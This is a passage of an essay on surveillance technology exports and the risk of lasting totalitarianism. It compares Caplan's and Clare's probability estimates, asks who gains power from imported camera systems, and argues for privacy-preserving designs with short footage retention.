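The last step in the chain, a world with few free countries, matters most to people who fear that tyranny could become permanent. The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known version of this argument in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He observed that twentieth-century totalitarian regimes ended in military defeat or softened when a new leader took over, as China did under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's death.

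A regime that wants to last must therefore control its succession. An extract on the economics website Econlib (2005) sets out Caplan's view that the existence of freer countries makes this difficult. Future leaders will learn about those countries, and the comparison can destroy their faith in the system they are due to inherit. If no free countries were left, that source of doubt would disappear. Better surveillance and longer lives for dictators would also help a regime last.

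Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. When he repeated the estimate on Econlib (2008), he described one "particularly scary scenario", in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the excuse for a world government. He didn't worry much about it, and told readers not to either.

Stephen Clare's 2024 assessment, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for an organisation that advises people on careers, covers roughly the next century. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds:

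0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

Clare's result is about 0.3%, though he admits considerable uncertainty about each number. This is much lower than Caplan's 5%, mainly because it covers a shorter period. Caplan's estimate covers ten centuries, so it comes to about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. His estimate also requires a world government, while Clare's includes the permanent loss of one large country. An older version of the 80,000 Hours page called Caplan's figure much too high because most long-lasting tyrannies would not last forever.

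AI has advanced quickly since 2024, so a reader might raise Clare's first number, the probability that permanent rule becomes possible. Raising it to 100% would bring the total to only 1.25%. The last number is the least certain, and it is low partly because Clare expects the rest of the world to resist. He counts 91 democracies, about half of all countries, so many countries might still resist.

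Camera exports have little bearing on Caplan's worst case, because selling surveillance systems does not merge countries. He put the risk at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall and at 25% if it falls to one. However, his argument about heirs depends on other countries being free as well as independent, and neither figure covers a world of 190 dictatorships.

Exports matter more in Clare's scenario of a single lost country, because its government could buy the technology instead of inventing it. They also matter for harms that are far from permanent. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for only four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. One extra decade of rule by a brutal leader is much more likely than a thousand years of it, and is reason enough for concern.

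### Where the power gathers

The argument so far treats the ruler who imports surveillance as the one who gains. Surveillance gives that ruler a searchable record of citizens' movements, which becomes more powerful when joined to other records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), summarising a Quartz article by Stephen Kafeero, reports that Uganda was exploring links between its facial recognition data and the tax and immigration authorities. A government with such links could use a tax audit or a delayed passport, rather than an arrest, to punish people who attend a rally.

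The exporting state may gain as well. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges Chinese companies and citizens to cooperate with its intelligence services, and a 2021 law on data security reinforced this. Weber concludes that whatever Chinese vendors collect abroad is effectively available to the Communist Party. But a company can hand over only the data it can access. Huawei may have access to a great deal of footage if its engineers maintain the servers from abroad, but little if the footage is stored in a local data centre without a remote connection.

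Beijing can benefit without seeing any footage. Weber argues that it gains when friendly autocrats survive, and that better-equipped police can help Beijing reach its critics abroad. Thailand, for example, regularly returns Chinese dissidents who have fled there. Lock-in also gives Beijing influence, because a government that needs Chinese parts and updates has reason to avoid a quarrel. Using that influence would hurt China, however, because every other customer would notice if it let one country's system fail.

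The supplying firms are the third beneficiary. In the AI-tocracy study, firms that won their first police contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 49%, and these included commercial software. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract, in places with similar unrest, came from another part of the government. Unrest in China thus helps pay for products that other governments later buy. Beraja and colleagues call the relationship mutually reinforcing, because AI strengthens the regime and the regime's orders stimulate more AI. The firms are still not independent powers. The same economists recall that the authorities detained Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, for months after he angered the Party.

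Highly capable AI could move power away from the importing rulers. Hadshar mainly worries that the few companies or governments controlling the best systems could come to outmatch everyone else. A president who rents such a system from abroad would have more power over citizens but less over the supplier. Hadshar stresses that this concentration of power is uncertain, and that strong competition could give many actors equally good AI. In that case, though, more rulers could buy AI that monitors citizens around the clock and use it without anyone's permission.

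### Before a democracy weakens

Privacy-preserving design acts on the first step of the chain by making a ruler's opponents harder to find. It can do little in a country whose ruler is already secure, because that ruler will not buy it. Its best chance to limit power is in a country that is still reasonably free when it chooses a system but may not remain so.

The time involved is long. Mauritius leased its cameras for 20 years. If a democracy had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, the chance of a breakdown at some point in such a lease would be:

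1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the chance of a bad government taking power were 1% a year, the chance of it happening within 20 years would be about 18%. The 1% rate is only an illustration, but it shows why a city council should plan for a bad government even if it trusts the present one. The council would give up some arrests now to guard against a government that may never take power.

If that government does come, it will inherit no record of past meetings and will have to pay for a new system before it can start keeping one. Lock-in would then benefit the public, because the switching costs that protect an established supplier would also delay the replacement of a privacy-preserving system. A ruler is often most vulnerable in the first months after a coup or a stolen election, and a delay of a year or two could cover that period. The delay would not prevent the government from using informers,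 phone taps or soldiers.

| Who gains power | What a privacy-preserving system would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| The importing ruler | No record of past movements to search | Phones, informers, police and army |
| The exporting state | Less footage worth obtaining | Reliance on foreign parts, updates and credit |
| The supplying firms | Less data from which to build new products | Income from sales and maintenance |

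AI models that search video also change what a privacy-preserving system has to protect against. Footage from ordinary cameras used to be fairly safe because nobody had time to watch it all. A government can now keep that footage and search it years later with software that did not exist when the city bought the cameras. Leaving out facial recognition is therefore no longer enough. Blurring faces is not enough either, because someone can still search for a tall man with a green rucksack and a limp. Blacking out whole bodies removes most of those clues, but not the way a person moves. The safest course for footage that must stay clear enough to use in court is to delete it within days unless someone has reported a crime.
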